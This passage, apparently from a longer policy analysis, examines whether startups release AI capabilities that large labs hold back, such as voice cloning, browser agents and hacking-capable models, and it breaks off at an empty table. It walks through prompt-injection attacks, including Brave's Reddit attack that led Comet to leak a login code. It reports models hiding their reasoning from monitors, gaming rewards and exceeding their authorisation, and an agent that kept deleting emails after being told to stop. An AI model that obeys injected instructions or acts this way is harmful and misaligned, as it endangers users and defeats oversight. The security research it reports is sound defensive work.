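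By 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all sold voice cloning, but only to customers they had approved. OpenAI limits cloning from recordings to "eligible customers", who apply through its sales team and must upload a separate recording of the speaker giving consent. Microsoft's MAI-Voice-2 clones a voice from 5 to 60 seconds of audio. Customers must apply for access and then supply a recorded consent statement, according to Microsoft's *MAI Voice 2 Model Card*. Google also requires customers to request access, and the speaker must read out a sentence confirming that they own the voice and agree to its use, according to Google Cloud's *Chirp 3*. Google may be planning a broader release. The Decoder's *Google appears to be preparing voice cloning for Gemini 3 Flash* described a hidden, not yet working option in Google's developer tools for creating a voice from a recording.

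Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* says that "No unlicensed voice cloning is possible". This is doubtful if the check is a recorded statement, because someone could use another tool to fake that recording. Vetting customers beforehand is probably stronger protection, but none of the four companies that Consumer Reports criticised relied on it.

#### What the delay achieved

OpenAI hoped its announcement would give society time to adapt, for example by persuading banks to stop accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity. A commentator for GZERO Media objected that nobody needed a limited trial to understand the risks, since criminals were already calling parents and imitating their children. That is a fair criticism of the trial as research. By March 2024, the public had been able to clone voices for at least 14 months, so OpenAI's restraint could not keep the capability from anyone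 determined to have it.

OpenAI's decision to limit voice cloning to a trial probably still prevented some casual misuse. ChatGPT had far more users than ElevenLabs, and a free cloning feature would have tempted people who would never look for a specialist service. Nobody has measured this effect. The decision may also have increased misuse, because an early and well-guarded product from OpenAI might have drawn honest customers away from companies with weak checks and pressured those companies to improve, although fraudsters would have stayed with the companies whose checks were weakest.

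Most of the people harmed in the meantime were those whose voices were copied or who believed the copies, not users of the products. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) quoted a Pindrop executive who said that such scams had become faster and more believable, though his company sells protection against them. Victims rarely learn which program made the voice, so it is impossible to say how much of this harm came from startups that sold what the large labs withheld.

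### Prompt injection

Agents mainly endanger the people who use them. An agent receives its user's instructions as text, and it also reads web pages and emails as text. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a page or message, perhaps in white letters on a white background, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. For example, if a woman asks her agent to draft replies to her emails, and one email contains a hidden instruction to forward everything marked "confidential" to a stranger, the agent forwards it. The attacker doesn't need a password because the agent is already logged in to her accounts.

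### Anthropic's trial in Chrome

In August 2025 Anthropic offered 1,000 subscribers to Max, its most expensive individual plan, an extension for Google's Chrome browser that let its model Claude click buttons and fill in forms for them. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* reported on 123 attempted attacks across 29 scenarios. Without safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one successful attack, an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted, and Claude deleted them without checking.

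Anthropic then trained filters to spot suspicious instructions, blocked financial and other high-risk websites, and improved Claude's standing instructions. These changes cut the attack success rate to 11.2%. On a separate set of four kinds of attack that exploit browser features, such as form fields invisible to people, the rate fell from 35.7% to zero. Claude could act without asking permission in these tests, but by default it asked before buying something or sharing personal data, so most users would have been somewhat safer than the figures suggest.

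The programmer Simon Willison called the 11.2% attack success rate "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that such agents should be released. Repeated attacks add support to his view. If each has an 11.2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a user who encounters ten has about a 70% chance of falling victim at least once.

Anthropic widened access as its results improved.

| Date | Who could use the extension | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
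|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 1,000 Max subscribers | 123 cases | 23.6% without safeguards, 11.2% with them |
| November 2025 | All Max subscribers | An automated attacker that adapts over 100 attempts | Opus 4.5: 7.6% with the original safeguards, 1.4% with new ones |
| By late August 2026 | Subscribers to any paid plan | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5 with November's safeguards: 16.7%; Opus 5 with current ones: 0% |

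The rows use different tests, so they don't form a single trend. The model Opus 4.5 looked fairly safe in November 2025, when 1.4% of attacks succeeded, but much less safe against the stronger attacks of 2026. The latest result of zero means only that none of the attacks in that test worked. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that the company retired its earlier test because none of its attacks worked against the newest models. On the stronger test, 3.8% of the attacks that reached Opus 5 succeeded before Anthropic added its other safeguards.

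The delay achieved more here than in voice cloning, because most of Anthropic's customers had to wait and got a safer product as a result. In November, Anthropic also tested an older model, Sonnet 4, with both sets of safeguards. The original safeguards let through 10.7% of attacks and the new ones 2.0%. Since the model was the same in both tests, the improvement came from three months of work on the safeguards, not from a better model. These are Anthropic's own measurements, and the company acknowledged that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk.

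### Perplexity's Comet

Perplexity, a startup best known for its AI search engine, launched its browser Comet in July 2025, about seven weeks before Anthropic's trial. Comet could read pages and act on them for its user. At first it was available to subscribers paying $200 a month and people admitted from a waiting list. Perplexity made it free for everyone in October.

Artem Chaikin and Shivan Kaul Sahib, who work for the browser company Brave, found that when a user asked Comet for a summary of a page, it passed the page's text to the model without marking it off from the user's request. In Chaikin and Sahib's *Agentic Browser Security*, they described how they had exploited this with a comment on the discussion site Reddit:

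1. They hid instructions in the comment behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks on it.
2. A user opened the page and asked Comet to summarise it.
3. Comet followed the hidden instructions, looked up the user's email address on Perplexity's website and requested a login code.
4. It opened the user's Gmail account and read the code.
5. It posted the address and the code as a reply on Reddit, where an attacker could use them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

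Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity's first fix, two days later, was incomplete. The second seemed to work, so Brave published its findings on 20 August. It later found that attacks of this kind were still possible. Willison (2025), in *Agentic Browser Security*, wrote that Brave had found "security holes you can drive a truck through".

Brave was developing a competing agent and stood to benefit from Comet's failures, but it published enough detail for others to check the attack. The attack was a demonstration, and neither Brave nor Willison described a theft from a real Comet user. One benefit of Comet's early release was that outsiders could examine it in ways they could not examine an extension limited to 1,000 people. According to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in its own browser, Atlas. But Perplexity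 could have followed Brave's first recommendation, to separate the user's instructions from the page's contents, before releasing Comet.

When Perplexity released Comet, larger labs were not withholding this kind of agent from the public. Anthropic had let developers build programs that operate a computer since October 2024, and OpenAI had sold its browsing agent, Operator, since January 2025. Comet also came out before Anthropic's trial, so Perplexity was following OpenAI into the market more than it was exploiting Anthropic's caution.

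### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, a free agent by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger, had far fewer restrictions than the one Anthropic was testing in Chrome. Steinberger first published it under another name in November 2025, and it became hugely popular in late January 2026. It runs on the user's own computer, is controlled through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and can read files, send emails and run commands. It has no language model of its own, so users connect it to one from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI and pay for what they use. Anthropic was therefore limiting its own agent while supplying the model for less restricted ones. When a lab sells its model to developers, it leaves them to decide how much their agents may do.

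OpenClaw soon had security problems. Researchers found that clicking a malicious link could give an attacker control of a user's OpenClaw, a flaw the project fixed at the end of January. OpenClaw also lets people install add-ons written by strangers. The security company Koi Security checked 2,857 of them and reported in early February that 341 were malicious, many of them designed to install password-stealing software. An agent can also do damage without an attacker. Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, wrote that month that OpenClaw had deleted emails from her inbox and continued after she told it to stop. So some users were harmed or at serious risk while Anthropic was still improving its safeguards. But they had installed an experimental program and given it control of their computers, and many of them must have known this was risky.

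Steinberger has said that he built OpenClaw because he wanted such an assistant and nobody had made one. The large labs' caution may have been one reason nobody had, so it could have contributed to the release. But he was giving the program away and had no competitor to beat, which makes OpenClaw more like the students' copy of GPT-2 than like Character.AI. In mid-February 2026 he joined OpenAI to work on personal agents, and OpenAI promised to support OpenClaw under an independent foundation. As in Google's deal for Character.AI's founders, a large lab hired someone who had released what larger companies were still approaching carefully, but OpenAI hired Steinberger within weeks of his product's success.

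## Restricted frontier models in 2026 and how far behind smaller developers are

Anthropic's restriction of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a better test of what withholding a model can achieve than OpenAI's limits on its voice-cloning tool, because the public could already buy voice cloning elsewhere. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, no other developer had released a model comparable at finding and exploiting software flaws. The restriction could therefore limit access to these capabilities until other developers caught up, and government testers have since measured how far behind some of them were.

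### What Anthropic and OpenAI restricted

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft. According to Fortune (2026), the programme was meant to help makers of critical infrastructure find and repair flaws. If they did so before attackers had an equally capable model, attackers would have fewer flaws to exploit.

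In June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which is built on a newer model, Mythos 5, with added filters that block advanced hacking requests. Access to Mythos 5 itself remained limited to Glasswing members. A need to save computing power would not explain why Anthropic sold Fable 5 to everyone and blocked only advanced hacking, though it might partly explain the earlier restriction on Mythos Preview, since large models are expensive to run. OpenAI had done something similar with Voice Engine, selling preset voices while withholding voice cloning.

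The US government then interrupted access with temporary export restrictions. A smaller developer might gain customers from such an interruption, but it would not be benefiting from Anthropic's caution, because Anthropic wanted to sell access.

By September OpenAI was restricting models too. It announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety rules. The version it sold to the public refused advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full capability for a small group of testers. It also limited access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

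Seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Paying ChatGPT customers and developers got it the same day, 17 November, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). It also meets OpenAI's Critical threshold, and OpenAI had strengthened its monitoring for unauthorised actions, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Major AI Performance Upgrades*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reported that stricter safeguards might also interfere with some legitimate security research. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the fault that stopped GPT-6.1 or decided that closer monitoring was enough.

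| Model | Date in 2026 | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | Members of Project Glasswing |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April | The public, with safeguards |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | The public, with advanced hacking requests blocked |
| GPT-6 Astra | From 3 September | Selected customers first, then the public, with advanced hacking requests refused |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Nobody outside OpenAI |
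| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | The public, with stricter safeguards |

#### Models that may never come out

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported on 24 November that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills cited more than two dozen unnamed sources. She said the employees worried mainly about controlling the models. Models that learn by trial and error get better at cheating when cheating earns a higher score, and the most advanced ones had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones.

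These are anonymous accounts of a debate, and neither company told Mills it had decided to keep a particular model private permanently. Some employees feared that executives would put profit first. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's said that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", but also that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July were unreleased, which supports that last remark.

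Keeping a model private also makes comparisons between released models harder to interpret, because smaller developers could seem to be catching up with the large labs while the labs' private models moved further ahead.

### A large rival followed first

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model must attack in 32 steps. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview's early result on this test. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts the two models' gains in hacking ability among the largest AISI has seen since it began testing in 2023.

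Training a model of that kind takes longer than 16 days, so OpenAI must have been building GPT-5.5 well before it learned what Anthropic would do. The two companies, which are about the same size, were developing their models in parallel. OpenAI might still have brought the launch forward, or loosened its limits, because Anthropic had left the public market open. A change to OpenAI's launch plan after 7 April would be evidence of that.

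Anthropic and OpenAI differed more over access than over capability. People could buy GPT-5.5 for ordinary programming, while Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to a limited number of organisations it had chosen. Neither model was supposed to help someone break into a network, but OpenAI relied on safeguards to detect dangerous requests from a very large number of strangers. GPT-5.5 therefore gave the public some additional access to Mythos-like capability, and how much depends on how well those safeguards worked.

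### Whether small models can find the same flaws

Two security companies claimed that the capability Anthropic was withholding was already available. AISLE, a startup that uses AI to find software flaws, showed small, cheap models the relevant code from examples that Anthropic had publicised. All eight models it tried, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, spotted a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had featured prominently. Vidoc reported that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which anyone could pay to use, reproduced several of Anthropic's findings, some fully and some in part.

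Critics objected that the models had been told where to look. This is a serious objection because most of the work of finding a flaw is searching through code that is nearly all sound. Suppose one of a program's 10,000 functions is dangerous. A model that always recognises it but raises a false alarm on 5% of the others will also report about 500 harmless functions, and someone has to check every report. Showing the model only the relevant code removes that problem.

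A fair reply is that a developer can write software that divides a program into pieces, gives each piece to a cheap model and automatically checks each reported flaw. AISLE's business depends on such systems, so it has both expertise and a commercial interest in the conclusion. A convincing test would give the small models and Mythos Preview the same complete programs and budget, then count the flaws found and the false alarms.

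Finding a flaw is also easier than exploiting it. ExploitBench, a test developed at Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model a known flaw in part of the Chrome browser and measures how far it gets towards taking control of the target. The best open-weight model of June 2026, GLM-5.2, never gained full control in 41 tasks. AISLE and Vidoc showed that public models could do one part of the job under favourable conditions, but not that a smaller developer had released a model comparable to Mythos Preview.

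### The lag in AISI's tests

AISI's July 2026 analysis measures the lag more carefully. The institute tested two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek's V4-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, and for each looked for an earlier closed model with about the same results. (People can use a closed model only through its developer.) The lag is the number of months between the two releases.

Most of the evidence comes from 70 short tasks that each test a particular hacking skill. AISI grades them by the experience a person would need:

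- 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security.
- 25 call for roughly one to three years in security.
- 19 call for three to ten years.
- 8 call for more than ten years.

AISI gave each model five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, with up to 100 million tokens per run. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours.

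| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| V4-Pro | The Last Ones | None: it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI summarises this as a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This slightly overstates V4-Pro's performance, because on the simulated network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not among the best closed models at hacking. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has far fewer networks than short tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill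 or because it loses track of what it is doing during a long task.

Two models are weak evidence of a trend. AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, because GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched older models. If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between early August and early November 2026.

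#### Cost and safeguards

Price also matters, because an attacker who can afford many attempts can make up for some unreliability. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one run with Opus, someone could try about 70 times with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in each pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4-Pro. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its real costs may have differed.

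V4-Pro's safeguards barely hindered the testers. The model refused a few of the short tasks, but not persistently enough to prevent the test. A developer that publishes a model's weights also can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and anyone with the weights can often undo its refusal training.

The open models can probably do more than the results show, because AISI made no special effort to get the best out of them. But the simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a good score doesn't mean that a model could break into a well-protected company. The lag also applies only to hacking. Open weights help defenders too, since they can run such a model privately, adapt it to their own systems and rely on it not to change. Hugging Face used open-weight models when it fought off the July attack, according to The Decoder.

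### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, about five weeks after Fable 5 came out. Fortune reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027. K3 scored close to Fable 5 on popular general tests, and Moonshot published the weights later that month, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

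K3's hacking ability was much further behind. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model before its weights came out. The figures below come from their report, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and from The Decoder's account of it.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
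| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% on average |
| Full control of the target, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Steps completed on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 on average | 17 on average | 28.5 on average |

K3's eight-point lead over GLM-5.2 on 41 tasks could be partly luck, although K3 also got further into the simulated network. The 44-point gap between K3 and the American models is too large to be luck. Even if Moonshot did distil Claude, Anthropic's filters probably don't explain the whole gap, because The Decoder reported that K3 was also well behind in mathematics, which Anthropic has no reason to block. Distillation could still explain both the 44-point gap and the gap in mathematics if it teaches a model common tasks better than difficult ones.

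The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to see the most those models could do, an option ordinary customers don't have. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. K3 could therefore be the more useful hacking tool for someone without special access, despite its lower score.

K3 also completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, which only four closed models had done before. The best two of the four succeeded six and seven times out of ten. An attacker might accept K3's lower success rate. If it succeeded 10% of the time against small, poorly defended networks, someone who tried ten of them would have a 65% chance of completing the attack on at least one. This assumes the attacker already has a foothold in each network, as the models did in the test, and that no failed attempt alerts the next target.

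K3 therefore partly meets the test of a comparable product. It can do a cruder version of what Anthropic considered dangerous, and anyone with enough computing power can run it. There is no sign that Anthropic's restraint prompted Moonshot to release it. Moonshot had been publishing the weights of its Kimi models since 2025, before Mythos Preview existed, and it promoted K3 for programming and office work. K3 looks like a case of parallel development, in which a startup's models gained some hacking ability as they improved generally.

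### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot provided the clearest counterexample in 2026 to the claim that startups release capabilities larger labs have withheld. When it launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, it announced that it had deliberately made the model worse at hacking. It had built a dangerous capability and chose to release a weaker version, despite competition.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with a great deal of further training. According to Maier's (2026) summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot found that the model kept getting better at exploiting flaws as that training increased, and traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security exercises in its practice tasks. The company removed both, kept the ordinary programming tasks, and compared the result with a similar version trained on everything.

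Moonshot made the comparison on its own unpublished test, which asks a model to take control of software with recently disclosed flaws. The unrestricted version solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts and the released one solved 81.0%, so the share of unsolved tasks doubled from 9.5% to 19%. The difference matters less to an attacker who can keep trying. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, the released model would need between four and five attempts to match the unrestricted one's result in three.

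#### Whether the cut was real, and whether it mattered

Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, as promised, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The licence lets people use, modify and redistribute the model, and its main conditions apply to large businesses. A company that sells access to the model and has revenue above $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. Size is a more practical obstacle, because the model won't run on a home computer. The full weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, and even a heavily compressed copy needs about 1.4 terabytes.

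The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* noted at the launch that nobody had independently verified the results. No outside check seems to have followed by late November. Publishing the weights lets other people test the released model but not the unrestricted version, so they can't measure how much Moonshot reduced the model's hacking ability unless the company shares the unrestricted version with a tester such as AISI.

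By Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro is far better at hacking than K3. IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reproduced the company's results, which include scores for competing models.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 42.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0 | 30.4 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7 | 20.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 15.0 |

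K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench in July, when the leading American models averaged 76.2%. If Moonshot's reported 74.7% is right, a model that anyone could download had almost reached that average by early November. The comparison is rough because government testers produced the July figures and Moonshot produced the later one, possibly with different settings. Still, the result fits a lag of several months for open-weight models and suggests that the lag AISI measured had not suddenly grown after Mythos Preview.

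The cut may also have made little difference to what attackers could get, because they could use a competitor's model instead. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% on Moonshot's unpublished test, higher than K3.1 Pro.

The cut also did Moonshot little harm. The company reported that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming, close to Opus 5.5 and ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Most customers want programming and not hacking, so the gain from release, G in the release rule, would hardly have fallen. Moonshot may have had other motives, since China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools only a week earlier. The episode is good evidence that a startup will give up some capability when it loses little by doing so, but we can't infer from it what Moonshot would do if its customers were paying for the dangerous capability.

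#### A limit that moves

Moonshot explained its decision by saying that it aims not to publish weights for models whose hacking ability exceeds the best already available. It argued that K3.1 Pro was behind closed models that had been public for at least three months, and that open models help defenders inspect old software that few people review.

Under this rule, if American labs released nothing stronger for a year, Moonshot would have to hold its own open models at the same level, so it would be following the labs' restraint instead of undercutting it. But the rule also lets Moonshot's limit rise every time a large lab releases a better model, however dangerous that model is. And it counts a model's hacking ability as already public even if people can use the model only behind filters. Fable 5.1 may be better than K3.1 Pro at exploiting flaws, but Anthropic tries to stop its customers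 from using it that way, and Moonshot can't do the same with weights that people have downloaded.

### Whom withholding delays

When a lab withholds a hacking model, it delays defenders as well as attackers. In July 2026, Commey modeled whom the delay affects and whether defenders can use the time better than attackers can. The answer depends on which happens first: defenders deploy their fixes, a substitute for the withheld model appears, or the lab releases the model to everyone.

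Let μ be the rate at which defenders finish. If they need 3 months on average, μ is 1/3 per month. Let λ be the rate at which substitutes arrive, so an average of 5.5 months, the middle of AISI's range, makes λ 1/5.5. The lab plans to withhold the model for τ months. If both rates are constant, the chance that neither defenders nor a substitute have arrived after t months is e^(−(μ+λ)t). Adding up the chance that defenders finish at each moment before τ gives the chance that they win the race:

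μ/(μ+λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

With no planned release, defenders would finish before a substitute appears about 65% of the time (μ/(μ+λ)). If the lab plans to release after 6 months, there is a 95% chance that defenders will have finished or a substitute will have appeared by then. Multiplying the two gives about a 62% chance that defenders finish first. The substitute comes first in about 34% of cases, and the lab's own release comes first in the remaining 4% or so.

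| Average time defenders need | Average time until a substitute | Planned delay | Chance that defenders finish first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5.5 months | 6 months | 62% |
| 3 months | 8 months | 6 months | 68% |
| 3 months | 5.5 months | 2 months | 42% |
| 3 months | 5.5 months | 12 months | 65% |
| 1 month | 5.5 months | 6 months | 85% |
| 12 months | 5.5 months | 6 months | 25% |

If a substitute takes 8 months to appear, the middle of the range AISI found for 2025, the chance rises by only six points. Doubling the planned delay from 6 to 12 months adds even less, because a substitute has usually appeared by then. How quickly defenders work matters far more. A lab that wants the delay to do some good should therefore spend it helping people repair their systems, which was the purpose of Glasswing.

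But some defenders need more time than others. If a fifth of organisations have early access and need 1 month on average, while the rest need 12, a typical organisation has about a 37% chance of finishing in time. Glasswing's members make software that many other organisations use, so their repairs can protect organisations that never had access to Mythos Preview. Those organisations still have to install the updates, and a hospital with old equipment may take much longer than Apple or Microsoft.

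The formula assumes a constant rate, so a substitute is as likely to appear in the first week as in any later week. A developer that is several months behind can't catch up at once, so this assumption probably makes the formula understate the chance that defenders finish first. If the substitute always arrived after exactly 5.5 months, defenders who needed 3 months on average would finish first 84% of the time. Measuring how long organisations take to install repairs would improve the estimate more than a better guess about when a substitute will appear.

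The result also depends on what counts as a substitute. GPT-5.5 arrived after 16 days, and if it counts, an average wait that short lowers the defenders' chance to about 15%. It should count only for attackers who could get past OpenAI's safeguards. That restriction doesn't apply to an open-weight model such as K3.1 Pro, because attackers can run it without the developer's safeguards.

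## How a smaller rival's release changes what the cautious lab does

When a startup releases a substitute for a withheld capability, the lab that withheld it has to reconsider whether to release its own. Withholding the capability now protects the public less and may hurt the lab more, so the lab might release it even if it thinks the capability is as dangerous as ever.

Under the release rule, a startup's launch can lead a large firm to release a product it had withheld. In the earlier example, the firm held back because release would bring in only $50 million and cost $60 million, of which $40 million was expected damage to its other business and $20 million was sales taken from its old products. If a startup launches the same product, the firm loses that $20 million whether or not it releases its own. Release then costs it only the $40 million, so it will go ahead if its share of the new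 market is worth more than that. The expected damage could also shrink as customers get used to the product's faults, or grow if the startup's version causes a scandal.

### Image generators in 2022

In 2022 four developers had programs that could turn a written description into a convincing picture. OpenAI gave a few testers access, Google kept its systems private, and two startups, Midjourney and Stability AI, opened theirs to everyone.

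| Date in 2022 | Developer | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6 April | OpenAI | Announces DALL-E 2, for a small group of testers |
| 18 May | OpenAI | Says it will admit up to 1,000 people a week |
| 23 May | Google | Describes Imagen but doesn't release it |
| 22 June | Google | Describes Parti but doesn't release it |
| 12 July | Midjourney | Opens its test version to everyone |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Says it will invite a million people in the coming weeks, and starts charging |
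| 22 August | Stability AI | Publishes the weights of Stable Diffusion |
| 19 September | OpenAI | Lets users upload and edit photos of real faces |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Drops the waiting list |
| 2 November | Google | Announces a very limited trial of Imagen |

Midjourney, a self-funded company with about ten staff, ran its generator on its own servers and could block prompts or ban users. Stability gave up that control by letting anyone with a good gaming computer run Stable Diffusion, and users soon learned to switch off its filter for sexual images.

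Stability's founder, Emad Mostaque, defended open release in August 2022, telling TechCrunch that the technology would become common anyway and that developers who didn't trust the public with it were being paternalistic. In October he told the *New York Times* that he trusted the community more than a central, unelected body. Openness also suited Stability's business. The company sold an online version of the generator and planned to build custom models for other firms. It raised $101 million that October at a valuation of about $1 billion.

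Stable Diffusion passes the first three tests for undercutting, but the larger labs' restraint probably did not lead to it. Researchers in Munich had published the method behind it in December 2021, more than three months before OpenAI announced DALL-E 2. Midjourney also had a working version by early 2022. Both systems appear to have been developed in parallel with DALL-E 2. However, OpenAI had described the first DALL-E in January 2021 without releasing it, and volunteers spent much of the following year building open alternatives. OpenAI's secrecy may have encouraged the whole field, even if it did not prompt either system.

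#### Why OpenAI opened DALL-E 2

When OpenAI allowed users to edit faces, it told them that improvements to its safety system had reduced the danger of deepfakes. Nine days later, when it dropped the waiting list, it said it had made its filters more robust and found new ways to detect misuse. Some evidence supports this explanation. OpenAI had planned from the start to widen access in steps, and it reported in May that its systems had flagged fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly. It also continued to block sexual and violent pictures, which it might not have done if it had only been matching Stable Diffusion.

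The timing suggests that competition mattered too. At 1,000 people a week, admitting a million would have taken 19 years. Eight days after Midjourney opened to the public, OpenAI announced that it would invite that many within weeks. A paid launch takes longer than eight days to plan, so OpenAI must have been preparing it already, but it may well have known that rivals were close. It then removed two more limits within six weeks of Stable Diffusion's release. Those limits sent customers elsewhere, since someone stuck on a waiting list, or with a family photo to edit, could now use a free alternative.

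Both explanations may be true, since better filters could have made wider access acceptable while rivals made it urgent. Detailed test results from before and after each change would help to distinguish between them. If the filters had barely improved between July and September, competition would be the better explanation.

Google faced the same rivals but did little in response. The general public could not freely use Imagen until more than a year after Stable Diffusion came out. Google earned nothing from generating images, and Midjourney was not taking customers from Google Search. OpenAI had more to lose by waiting because it had just started charging for DALL-E 2.

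### Google after ChatGPT

Chatbots threatened Google's search business, which brought in most of its revenue. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Google was offering its own chatbot, LaMDA, only to small groups through a test app. Three weeks later the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January 2023 the newspaper reported that Google planned to present more than 20 AI products that year, "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing technology, and speed up fairness and ethics reviews through a "green lane".

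This is stronger evidence than the timing of DALL-E 2's expansion because it concerns the company's rules for accepting risk, not just its launch dates. Google announced Bard, a chatbot built on LaMDA, on 6 February 2023 and began giving the public access in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

That April, Bloomberg reported that one employee who tested Bard before its launch had called it "a pathological liar", and that Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance team, had overruled reviewers who thought Bard was not ready. Gennai disputed this. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who decided that a limited, experimental launch was appropriate. On either account, Google launched Bard despite risks its own reviewers had identified.

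Google still took some precautions. It launched Bard with a waiting list, a smaller version of LaMDA and an "experiment" label. It also remained sensitive to embarrassment. In February 2024 it stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after users complained about historically inaccurate ones.

Google's leaders have since described the change. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, denied in 2023 that he had personally issued a code red. At a conference in October 2025, he said that Google's chatbot still had too many problems to release in 2022, and that the company would probably have launched it a few months later. He said he knew that "the window had shifted" when ChatGPT came out. In December 2025, Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said the company had been too scared to show people its chatbots because they "say dumb things".

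Pichai has an interest in presenting Google as nearly ready. If he is right, ChatGPT brought Google's release forward by months but did not cause it. But he also acknowledged that a rival's release had changed what people would accept from Google. That change could reduce R, the release rule's term for damage to the firm's other business, without making the chatbot any safer.

OpenAI was much smaller than Google, but Microsoft added to the pressure. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, and it put an OpenAI model into its Bing search engine the day after Google announced Bard. "I want people to know that we made them dance," Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge. Google might have reacted more slowly to a startup that had no partner with a search engine.

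### What the labs' safety policies allow

Google made its decision after ChatGPT appeared, but several labs have since written down in advance how a rival's behaviour could affect their safeguards. By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks for managing severe risks from AI. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation in London, found that at least six of the thirteen explicitly or implicitly compared a model's risks with those of competitors' models. These companies consider what the paper calls "marginal risk", the danger that a model adds to what already exists.

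| Company | Latest text found | What a rival must have done | What the company may then do |
|---|---|---|---|
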